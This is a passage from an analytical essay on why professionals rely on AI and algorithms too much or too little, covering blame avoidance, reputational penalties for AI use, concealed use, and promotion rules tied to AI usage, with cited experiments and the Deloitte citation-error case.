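*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) reports an experiment on whether managers use algorithms differently when they expect others to examine their figures. It compares operating decisions, such as whether to sell a building, with reporting decisions about what to tell outsiders, such as the building's value in the accounts. Managers usually face more pressure to justify the figure in a reporting decision.

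The 410 participants were online workers, not managers. Each imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar ones. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and the other half to report on a small business loan application. All participants then received a second estimate, from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their own. The second estimate was always 6% below the participant's first.

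The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Someone who began at $300,000, received advice of $282,000 and settled on $291,000 would score 0.5. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they scored 0.72 if reporting the value and 0.53 if deciding whether to sell.

The extra reliance was specific to the algorithm, as one would expect if people thought a computer's estimate would be easier to defend. The estate agent's advice had a weight of 0.58 among people who were reporting, and the averages imply about 0.57 among those deciding whether to sell. Caution about overstating a value on a loan application doesn't explain this pattern. The advice was always lower than the first estimate, so caution should have made people follow the agent more as well.

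A second experiment, with 101 people, supports this reading. Participants had to report a value for the loan application and could choose whether to consult the algorithm or the estate agent. The algorithm was preferred by 54% of those told to be objective, while 63% of those told to be accurate preferred the estate agent. The difference was only marginally significant. Participants also thought that humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. If professionals think the same way, some may choose an algorithm because it looks impartial, even when they expect a human adviser to be more accurate.

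Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted their main result, and it mostly disappeared when participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate. People who were reporting then gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.70, and those deciding whether to sell gave it 0.65. The pressure was also mild. Concern about justifying the use of the advice averaged 3.82 on a seven-point scale among people who were reporting and 3.44 among the others, and nobody had a job at stake. The experiment shows that a need to justify a figure can increase reliance on an algorithm, but not whether the extra reliance was excessive, because it did not establish what the house was worth.

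### Following a better judge

The same difficulty applies to Kentucky and leads to the main objection to this account. Protection from blame makes people follow recommendations more often. If the recommendations are better than the decisions people would make without them, following them more often is an improvement, and the problem beforehand was under-reliance.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence for the objection. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and often overrode the recommendation. Comparing raw misconduct rates would have been unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases 90% of defendants will see more misconduct than an equally skilled judge who releases 60%. The paper therefore compares each judge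 with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who released 80% of defendants is measured against the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This comparison requires knowing what the detained defendants would have done if released, which no court knows. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because cases reached judges more or less at random. Defendants whom a strict judge detained resembled some of those whom a lenient judge released, so the behaviour of those released defendants suggests how the detained ones would have behaved.

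Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. Overriding raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For most of these judges, a career incentive to follow the algorithm would have reduced mistakes. Fear of blame may explain some of the bad overrides. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event, while Albright points out that it would also make sense if judges faced worse consequences for lenient mistakes after such events.

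The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight than their colleagues on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm took into account. Asking about these things is a reasonable check and sometimes shows that the recommendation is wrong. If the protection that comes from following the algorithm led these judges to stop asking, they would be over-relying on it in the strict sense. The same incentive could therefore improve some judges' decisions and make others' worse.

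These findings also don't settle whether Kentucky's judges were right to comply. They come from another place and another tool, and Kentucky's recommendations partly reflected the state's values. The state could have matched its judges' existing leniency by recommending release only for scores below 4, but it chose to recommend release for all scores below 14. Both rules are based on the same predictions, but they differ in how much misconduct the state will accept to keep people out of jail. Without agreement on that, nobody can say which recommendations were wrong. Albright's study is therefore evidence that judges followed the recommendations more often, but not that they over-relied on them.

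### When the person takes the blame

Another objection is that following a machine may offer little protection. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

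If this is common, F in the arithmetic above is larger than the cover account assumes, and could even exceed O. Suppose a mistake made by following the AI brought twice the penalty of one made by overriding it. The threshold for overriding would fall to one third, so fear of blame would lead doctors to under-rely on the AI, rejecting its advice even when they thought it had only a 40% chance of being wrong.

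*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) tested how people divide responsibility between a user and a system. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated factory inspection. One student, the user, saw rectangles of different heights and had to decide which represented defective items, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly, which was about as well as the users could do alone.

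Douer and Meyer defined the user's responsibility as the part of the user's choices that the system's alerts could not predict:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the user's choice, Y is the alert, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Responsibility is 0% for someone who always does what the system indicates and 100% for someone whose choices are unrelated to the alerts. Under the best strategy, users' responsibility would have been 12% with the better system and 69% with the weaker one. Their actual figures were 49% and 81%, so they relied too little on both systems, especially the better one.

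Users tended to blame the weaker system for bad results. They rated its ability to spot defects below their own, although the two were equal. The observers gave too little weight to how good each system was. On a scale from 1 to 7, users rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one, while observers rated the users' responsibility at 4.2 and 3.1. A manager who thinks like these observers could hold employees responsible for errors made by sensibly trusting a good tool. However, the questions were about how much the user had contributed, not whether anyone deserved punishment.

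There is some sign of the same tendency in the workplace. In *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a study of a factory control room, Douer and colleagues found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. The study covered a simple form of automation and one kind of failure, and few people held the relevant jobs.

Supervising a machine may also attract blame. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is bad news for professionals whose employers describe them as the human check on an AI. But blame can also shift from the human to the machine, as the cover account requires. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked people to judge fictional cases from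 driving, medicine and the military. In the last of the three studies, blaming the machine more was associated with blaming the human less.

In the same studies, blame depended on whether the human or machine had broken a norm. This suggests that how much following a tool protects someone depends on the customs of their profession. A person who follows a tool that competent colleagues normally follow has done nothing unusual and may escape blame when it fails. But if the profession expects independent judgment, following the tool may itself be seen as the failure.

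These experiments on blame measure how much responsibility people assign to someone who worked with a machine. None of them compares the penalty for following the machine when it is wrong with the penalty for overriding it when it is right. Whether following the machine protects a career depends on whether the second penalty is larger. An operator could receive far too much blame for following a faulty alert and still have good reason to follow the next one, if ignoring a correct alert would mean losing the job. Mock-jury experiments can compare the two mistakes directly by describing the same injured patient to all jurors and changing only whether the doctor followed the AI.

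## The case that relying on AI damages a reputation

Professionals want to avoid blame, but they also want to look skilled enough to keep, promote or hire again, and someone who always agrees with a machine can seem to add nothing to it. Concern for their image could therefore work against the incentive to follow AI for protection from blame, leading ambitious people to override good advice, avoid AI, or hide their use of it. Overriding good advice and avoiding a useful tool are both under-reliance, but someone who hides their use of AI may still accept too much of its output, too little, or the right amount.

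### Why a weak worker overrides a better algorithm

Weitzner (2024) models this pressure mathematically in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. A worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker has a private estimate and also sees an algorithm's forecast. Strong workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and weak workers are less accurate. Workers know their own type, but their manager initially considers the two types equally likely. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's final forecast and, later, the outcome. The worker cares only about looking strong, because future pay depends on it.

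Without an algorithm, this ambition does no harm. The manager can judge workers only by whether they turn out to be right, so the best way to look strong is to forecast honestly. Once there is an algorithm, the manager can also see who disagrees with it.

Suppose a weak worker is right 60% of the time, the algorithm 75% and a strong worker 90%, and that the workers' errors are independent of the algorithm's. A weak worker then disagrees with the algorithm in 45% of cases. The worker is right and the algorithm wrong in 15% of cases (0.6 × 0.25), and the algorithm is right and the worker wrong in 30% (0.4 × 0.75). Because the algorithm is right in two out of three disagreements, the firm would like weak workers to follow it every time. They would then be right in 75% of cases, compared with 67.5% if they overrode it in half of the disagreements. Strong workers are right in three out of four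 of their disagreements with the algorithm, so the firm would like them to override it.

This efficient arrangement cannot last. If weak workers always followed the algorithm, only strong workers would ever override it, and the manager would take any override as proof of strength, even one that turned out to be wrong. A weak worker could then pass for a strong one by overriding it. But if weak workers overrode the algorithm every time they disagreed with it, an override would no longer be proof of strength, and they would look better if they followed the algorithm's more accurate forecast. Weak workers therefore override only some of the time, just often enough that neither choice makes them look better on average.

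With the numbers above, that point comes when weak workers override the algorithm in about two thirds of disagreements. The table shows the manager's estimate, at that point, of the chance that a worker is strong.

| What the manager sees | If weak workers always followed | When weak workers override two thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm, right | 47% | 55% |
| Followed the algorithm, wrong | 9% | 14% |
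| Overrode the algorithm, right | 100% | 69% |
| Overrode the algorithm, wrong | 100% | 27% |

Weak workers are now right in about 65% of cases instead of 75%. They override the algorithm even though they know it is probably right, so telling them how accurate it is would not help.

The last column also shows where this account conflicts with the previous one. If following the machine gives professionals cover, then wrongly following it is safer for them than wrongly overriding it. In Weitzner's model, wrongly following it is more damaging, because a wrong override at least suggests confidence. Both could be true in different jobs. A public looking for someone to blame may forgive an official who followed the rules, while a manager deciding whom to promote may see no reason to reward following them.

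Workers can override the algorithm so often that the firm would do better with the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's example, weak workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and strong workers 62%. Weak workers override the algorithm in nearly every disagreement, and the average worker, with the algorithm's help, is right 58.5% of the time.

Weitzner considers two remedies. A fixed long-term wage would remove workers' incentive to prove their skill, but it might attract mainly weak workers. The firm could also hide the algorithm's forecast from the manager, though the people who maintain the algorithm would still see it, and the firm would be tempted to look. The problem should be smaller in jobs with many similar decisions, because the manager soon learns who is skilled. The model therefore fits a treasurer's forecasts or a large investment better than it fits a radiologist who reads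 thousands of scans. It also assumes that the outcome always becomes known, which is not true when a judge detains a defendant.

### Freelancers who wanted to be hired again

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) in effect tested the second remedy with an experiment that varied what an evaluator could see and counted the errors. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". After each choice, workers saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to repeat it for $20, based partly on scores from a human-resources specialist.

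A third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to predict who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so switching should not have counted against anyone.

Workers switched on 30.5% of images when only their accuracy was visible, and on 26.2% when their switching was visible too. Final accuracy was also lower in the second group, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. This is direct evidence of under-reliance, because no worker was more accurate alone than the AI, and accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of about 85%. Both groups followed the AI too little, and the group whose switching was visible followed it less.

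Scrutiny did not make workers better at rejecting bad advice while keeping the good. When observed workers switched to the AI's answer, they were right as often as unobserved workers, and when they kept their own answer, they were right less often. The averages imply that, per 100 images, being watched prevented less than one bad switch and roughly three good ones. Almog also simulated the unobserved workers rejecting a random 14% of the advice they had accepted. Their gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the observed workers gained.

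Half of the observed workers also received a reassurance that the specialist already knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had a good record on Upwork. Almog expected this to weaken the effect, since people with an established reputation have less to prove, but it made no detectable difference. Workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. One sentence from a new employer is a poor substitute for ten years of working together, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a good record frees people to take advice.

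To learn what the workers feared, Almog let them choose a compliment for their public feedback: that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgment. Only 11.9% of the unobserved workers chose confidence. Among workers who expected the feedback to mention their AI use, 25.8% did. (The instructions had reminded this group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may have prompted some of them.)

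The workers also marked one another down for using AI. Almog asked 93 workers from the observed groups who had returned for the second job to score 20 profiles showing other workers' accuracy and AI use. They earned 25 cents for each correct answer their partner gave, so they had a financial reason to pick accurate partners. Each percentage point of accuracy added one point to a profile's score, and each percentage point of AI use took away 0.36. A worker with 80% accuracy who had used the AI on half of the images therefore scored about the same as one with 69% accuracy who had used it on a fifth. Choosing partners this way would lower the workers' expected earnings on a job with the same AI, unless heavy users tend to do worse later than their accuracy so far suggests.

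### Embarrassment without a career at stake

A companion experiment casts some doubt on whether career incentives, in this case the chance to win a contract, explain the freelancers' behaviour. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave a similar task to 220 people recruited through the research website Prolific. Their bonus depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was right. At the end, everyone joined a video call of a minute or two to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their AI use with the average.

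Nothing depended on the researcher's opinion, and the participants would probably never meet the researcher again. Even so, people who expected the comparison switched to the AI's answer on about 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%, the same 2.7-percentage-point drop as on Upwork. More of them also said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27 in the other group).

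Embarrassment in front of a stranger therefore seems to be enough to cause under-reliance, even without any calculation about future pay. Career concerns may add to this effect, but these experiments can't show how much, because they used different participants and neither varied the size of the reward while keeping the observer the same. On Prolific, only the non-white participants reacted to being observed, while on Upwork the effect did not differ by ethnicity.

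### Who thinks less of people who use AI

Workers who expect to lose standing by using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a Fuqua School of Business podcast with the three researchers, observers judged AI users more harshly than people who had turned to a colleague or to other software, so the penalty is not just a general dislike of people who need help.

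These impressions can affect who gets a job. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) describes a hiring task in which participants had a real incentive to choose well. Those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

Doctors face a similar penalty from their peers. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read one of three descriptions of a doctor who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The patient and the prescription were the same in all three. On a scale from 1 to 7, clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when the doctor used it as the main tool for making it.

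Some of this penalty may be deserved. A colleague can reasonably think less of a doctor who leaves the decision to a chatbot, and fear of that reaction might prevent some over-reliance. Penalizing a doctor who used AI only as a check is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues point out that forming a plan before consulting AI may protect a doctor from just confirming its first suggestion. The clinicians therefore penalized what is probably the safer way to use AI, even though, on average, they considered generative AI useful for making assessments more accurate.

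The study probably overstates how much a real doctor would lose, because its participants knew almost nothing else about the person they were rating, while colleagues in a hospital have years of other evidence. But patients choosing a new doctor often know as little as the participants did. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which suggests that the penalty does not come mainly from an older generation.

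Software engineers imposed the penalty in an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), published in *Research*. All 1,026 engineers reviewed the same code, and those told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Dataconomy's *fear of judgment deters women from ai tools* (2025) gives the average ratings as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. The drop was 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male ones. The author's reputation suffered even though ratings of the code itself barely changed.

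Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* that nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Non-adopters rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, while adopters rated them only 0.02 lower. At the time, just 41% of the engineers in that company had adopted AI.

Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code with randomly varied labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. The reviewers gave lower ratings to authors labeled as junior, so they were not simply ignoring the labels, but some may have missed the AI note, which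 was part of a short message beside the code.

The penalty for using AI may not disappear once everyone uses it. Almog's freelancers had all just worked with AI, under observation, yet they still penalized each other for relying on it. This may be because they saw how heavily a colleague relied on AI, not only whether the colleague used it. Where nearly everyone uses AI, learning that a colleague used it reveals almost nothing, but learning that they accepted its advice twice as often as other people did still seems to reveal something. If so, the stigma may shift from using AI at all to relying on it heavily, which is the behaviour in Weitzner's model. An employer that rewarded AI use could weaken both kinds of stigma.

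### Avoiding AI and hiding it

A professional who expects AI use to hurt their reputation can use it less or hide it, and the choice depends partly on the tool. A hospital or court system that records each recommendation beside the final decision makes reliance hard to hide, so people there who worry about their image should override the tool more often. A chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record that an employer can see, so the user can keep the benefit and avoid the penalty. Results from the experiments on visible advice may therefore apply poorly to the writing, research and coding that many professionals now do with AI.

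In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer built by Anthropic asked people about AI at work. They found that workers often hid their AI use from managers and evaluators but discussed it openly with peers. One software developer said that the programmers share their tools with each other and "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished a task in 16 minutes, reported nothing and taken the rest of the day off.

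That developer was hiding spare time more than incompetence. Others had more reason to worry about their image. A teacher of young children used AI to write daily notes for parents and trained it on earlier notes to match their style. The teacher did not tell colleagues because of "a bit of stigma". Another worker sometimes added a grammatical mistake to AI-written reports to make them look human. None of these people was under-relying on AI. The interviews are self-reports, with no measure of the quality of the hidden work.

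People may hide their AI use most often where mistakes matter most. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research showing that people conceal AI use more often in high-stakes or sensitive tasks, and in tasks that others use to judge them personally. It also cites studies in which novices were penalized more than established professionals for work that seemed to come from AI, which would give people early in their careers the most reason to hide their use. Ling, Kale and Imas, cited by Almog, found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, so surveys that compare hidden use across countries probably miss some of it.

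### Do people check less when they hide it?

Nobody appears to have measured whether people who hide their AI use accept more of the AI's errors than people who disclose it, and either result is plausible.

When workers hide their use of AI, other people lose chances to help them. A supervisor who doesn't know that a report came from a chatbot has no reason to look for invented sources. A medical student in Van Nuenen's interviews described asking an AI medical tool questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life", and using it to check a diagnosis and plan before presenting them to the senior doctor. The senior doctor then hears a confident presentation and may not notice what the student doesn't understand. Workers let the AI cover up their uncertainty in 93% of the cases where it could.

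However, professionals who hide their use of AI have an extra reason to check its output, because an invented citation would reveal both the mistake and the use of AI. One scientist in the interviews checked every reference because the AI supplied nonexistent quotations about half the time and the people reviewing the application would know the subject. When interviewees discussed whether they could stand behind AI-assisted work, accounts of protecting that ability, for example by verifying sources, outnumbered accounts of giving it up by 1.39 to 1. *Learning from AVA* (2026), which studied professionals using an AI tool for policy and development research, similarly found that they considered accuracy essential but thought disclosure depended on context. These are statements about what people value, and people who value accuracy can still skip a check when they are busy.

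People who hide their AI use may also direct their extra care at the wrong errors. They most need to remove whatever looks like AI, such as a fake source or a telltale style. A wrong figure or a weak argument doesn't reveal AI use, because it looks like an ordinary human mistake. One technical writer, whose clients wanted AI-written text that detection software would not recognize, checked citations by asking the AI to quote a sentence from each source. That may expose some invented citations, but it relies on the tool that produced them.

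The closest experimental evidence is Almog's comparison on Upwork. Workers whose reliance on AI was hidden from the evaluator chose no less carefully between good and bad advice than workers whose reliance was visible. But their use of AI was not secret, since the employer had supplied it and knew that all of them were using it. Every worker also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, which someone secretly using a chatbot does not have to do.

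## The case that people do what promotion rewards

Checking AI output takes time, and employers usually can't see whether anyone has done it. They can see how many reports a consultant finishes, how many papers a doctor publishes and, increasingly, how often each employee logs in to an AI tool. If promotion depends on what employers can see, ambitious people will spend more time on visible work and less on checking. They may do so even if they know the AI is often wrong and don't expect using it to protect them from blame.

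Economists have a standard model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure well. With two duties, pay in their model is

pay = s + a × (measured volume) + b × (measured checking)

Here, s is a fixed salary, and a and b are the rewards for each duty. An hour of attention takes the same effort whichever duty it goes to, so the worker moves hours toward the duty that pays better. An employer who can't measure checking has to set b at zero, and any increase in a then draws hours away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of factory workers on piece rates, who may produce more goods of lower quality. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for the duties that compete with it. Sometimes a fixed salary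 is best, even if the employer can measure volume well.

Suppose that in ten hours a consultant can finish either 10 AI-drafted reports without checking them, of which 5% are seriously wrong, or 5 checked reports, of which 1% are seriously wrong. Each finished report earns one unit of credit toward promotion, so a consultant who checks earns five fewer units. Checking also cuts the expected number of serious errors from 0.5 to 0.05. If the firm traces one error in ten to its author, checking prevents only 0.045 traced errors on average, so it helps the consultant's promotion only if each traced error takes away more than about 111 units of credit. If the firm traces half of the errors, that threshold falls to about 22 units.

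Every error hurts the firm, whether or not the firm finds out who made it. If the firm loses the value of 50 reports with each serious error, it is much better off with the five checked reports. But if the firm traces one error in ten, a consultant who loses 50 units for each traced error still does better by skipping the checks.

A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > k, as explained earlier, and the promotion system determines much of k, which is what the worker gives up to make the check. A firm could therefore encourage checking by reducing the credit for each report, as well as by imposing heavier penalties. Halving the credit would halve the penalty needed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A firm could reward the people who draft reports for how many they produce and pay a separate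 checker a fixed salary. This would work better for citations than for forecasts, because someone checking a forecast might have to repeat most of the work.

### Promotion for using AI

Some employers now reward AI use itself. In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with around 780,000 employees, told associate directors and senior managers they would need "regular adoption" of its AI tools to reach leadership posts. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that the firm had begun to monitor some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The promotion rule exempted staff in 12 European countries, people working on US federal contracts and some joint ventures.

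Other employers have similar policies. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, said its 2026 reviews would assess how well employees had met its AI objectives, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). Its American advisory business also set many employees a 75% usage target and gave them a dashboard to compare themselves with their peers, according to Outlook Business. Ring, Amazon's home-security business, requires applicants for promotion to explain how they use AI in their jobs. Meta planned to assess "AI-driven impact" from 2026. The Ring and Meta policies at least cover what people achieve with AI, which log-in counts don't measure.

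Employers tie promotion to AI use mainly because many people won't use the tools otherwise. *‘If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an interview in which Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, compared the firm's rule to requiring employees to use a computer. Sweet also said that the firm had first spent three years getting people used to the technology. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms said that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff, according to The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage*. If senior people were avoiding tools that would have improved their work, they were under-relying on AI, and a promotion rule might reduce the problem. But two people familiar with Accenture's policy described some of the tools as "broken slop generators", and people who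 avoid a tool because it produces bad work are not under-relying on it.

Some of these policies have not lasted. Duolingo dropped AI use as a separate measure of performance after employees complained that it encouraged AI for its own sake, according to the human-resources association SHRM. Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for routine tasks such as emails and presentations because the bills were rising so fast. In October 2026 it limited central funding for one AI system, Claude, to $29 per employee a month, and heavier users had to find money in a project or team budget, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (2026). The reported reasons for these changes were cost and pointless use. No employer seems to have reversed a policy because it led employees to accept more wrong answers, although few would have had the data to notice.

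### What people do to meet a target

Employees have found easy ways to look like heavy AI users. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that this usage would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. The company later shut the leaderboard down, according to SHRM. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they had inflated their AI use for fear of seeming to use too little.

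These stories can't show how common the behaviour is. The best evidence on that is in *When Less Is More* (2026). Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained the text of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its AI assistant. The company had opened the assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff in March 2025 to help them find technical documents, customer records and regulatory material. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month.

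The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had tried the assistant, so the rule did get many people started. But most did little more than it required. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged in the last days of each month. Of all the queries, 31% were exact repeats of the employee's own earlier ones or had nothing to do with work.

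In July headquarters halved the target because employees had complained about how long it took to meet. Local offices announced the change at different times, and 15 of the 42 branches in the study kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, and 26 of these were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three. That drop was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a loss of about 12. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see.

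This is strong evidence for the part of the account that says people produce what their employer counts. Doing so probably took time from work that the company valued more. The evidence about over-reliance is much weaker. Someone who submits the same question ten times to fill a quota has probably not accepted the answer ten times, and may not have read it. Gong and colleagues did not observe what employees did with the answers, so they could not count errors. The incentive was also a small fine, while a promotion can be worth many times a month's pay.

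### Whether more use means less care

Log-ins are a poor measure of carelessness. A lawyer who uses AI every day and checks every citation logs in far more often than one who uses it once for a brief due that evening and files whatever it produces. A rule that rewards log-ins would favour the careful lawyer.

More use can still lead to more errors without anyone becoming more careless. Suppose a consultant uses AI for 20 tasks a month, the AI gets 10% of them wrong, and the consultant misses a quarter of the mistakes. Half an error a month gets through. If a promotion rule doubles the consultant's AI use, one error a month gets through. The total returns to half an error only if practice halves the share of mistakes that the consultant misses. (The consultant would also have made some mistakes when working without AI, so a fair comparison would subtract those.)

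Practice may well help. In *Behaviors Behind High-Impact AI Use* (2026), KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin analyzed 1.4 million AI interactions at work and found that sophisticated users differed from routine ones in how they framed problems and guided the AI's reasoning. They consider these skills teachable. But KPMG has an interest in the result, since it encourages its own staff to use AI. Framing a request well is also a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong, and people who get better at framing requests may see fewer mistakes and stop looking for them.

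The opposite worry is that pressure to use AI makes people accept poor work. DORA, a research programme on software development, warns that developers with an incentive to maximize output may accept low-quality AI-written code without reviewing it rigorously. This is plausible, but DORA offers it as an argument, not a measurement. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents told to use as much computing as possible cost far more than agents told to get correct results cheaply, and did slightly worse. Because the agents were following instructions, the simulation shows that heavy use can be wasteful but not how people respond to a promotion rule.

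No published study appears to link usage-based promotion to error rates, but Accenture's exemptions would allow researchers to look for a link. They could sample work by senior staff covered by the rule and senior staff exempt from it, from before and after February 2026, and count the AI errors that a reasonable check would have caught. Comparing how much each group's error rate changed would remove the effect of any differences between countries that stayed constant over the period. However, the cuts in AI spending later that year would make the results harder to interpret, and the senior staff covered by the rule may not write the first drafts.

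### Volume, deadlines and the Deloitte report

Employers rewarded people for the amount of work they finished long before they rewarded them for using AI. The multitask model applies more directly to rewards for output, because each hour spent checking reduces the amount of work a person finishes. Consulting firms often work to fixed fees and deadlines, so a slow, careful team can cost its partner money.

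A target for billable hours does not in itself discourage lawyers from checking AI output, because an hour spent looking up citations is as billable as an hour spent drafting. But a client who knows that AI produced the draft in a minute may object to paying for three hours of verification, and a partner may then remove those hours from the bill. Promotion can't explain most of the invented citations in American courts, because they came mainly from small and solo practices, where many lawyers had no promotion to seek. However, a need to take on more cases could have had a similar effect.

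The best-documented failure in consulting is a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the system that enforces job seekers' obligations. The final report, dated July 2025, cited two books that their supposed author said did not exist, according to the department's *Documents released under FOI*. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). An academic who studies welfare law noticed the errors and told journalists.

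Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter later released in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. At the end of the project, its team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Everyone on the team had received training on the limitations of AI and the importance of checking its output against sources. Reviewers had corrected some errors but missed others.

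This was over-reliance in the strict sense. The team had given the AI its complete list of sources, so checking the finished footnotes against it should have exposed any work that was not on the list. The error was also expensive and embarrassing. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and complained that nobody had told it that AI was the cause. Deloitte supplied a corrected version in September 2025, and the department published a further corrected version in February 2026.

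The case partly fits the promotion account. Clients rarely praise accurate footnotes, and a consultant who spends a day checking them has little to show for it. But Deloitte's letter does not mention deadlines, workload or what the team's promotions depended on, so any link to these is a guess. The reviewers may instead have seen formatting as harmless and not expected it to introduce references to nonexistent books. If so, they underestimated the chance of an error, as did many of the lawyers who filed invented cases. A fair test would compare error rates across many consulting reports from teams with different deadlines and rewards.

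### Promotion for publications

Universities in many countries consider the number of papers people have published when they appoint and promote staff. Many public hospitals in China for years required doctors to publish papers to reach senior posts, even if they spent nearly all their time treating patients and had little training in research. A doctor in that position has a strong reason to produce a paper quickly and much less reason to make it good. Central government guidance in 2020 and 2021 told institutions to give papers less weight, but hospitals may have been slow to change.

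AI makes formulaic papers much easier to write. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) counted papers that used data from a large American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. These papers follow a template, and the data are free. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared from January to early October 2024. Of the 316 published from 2021 onward, 292 had lead authors in China.

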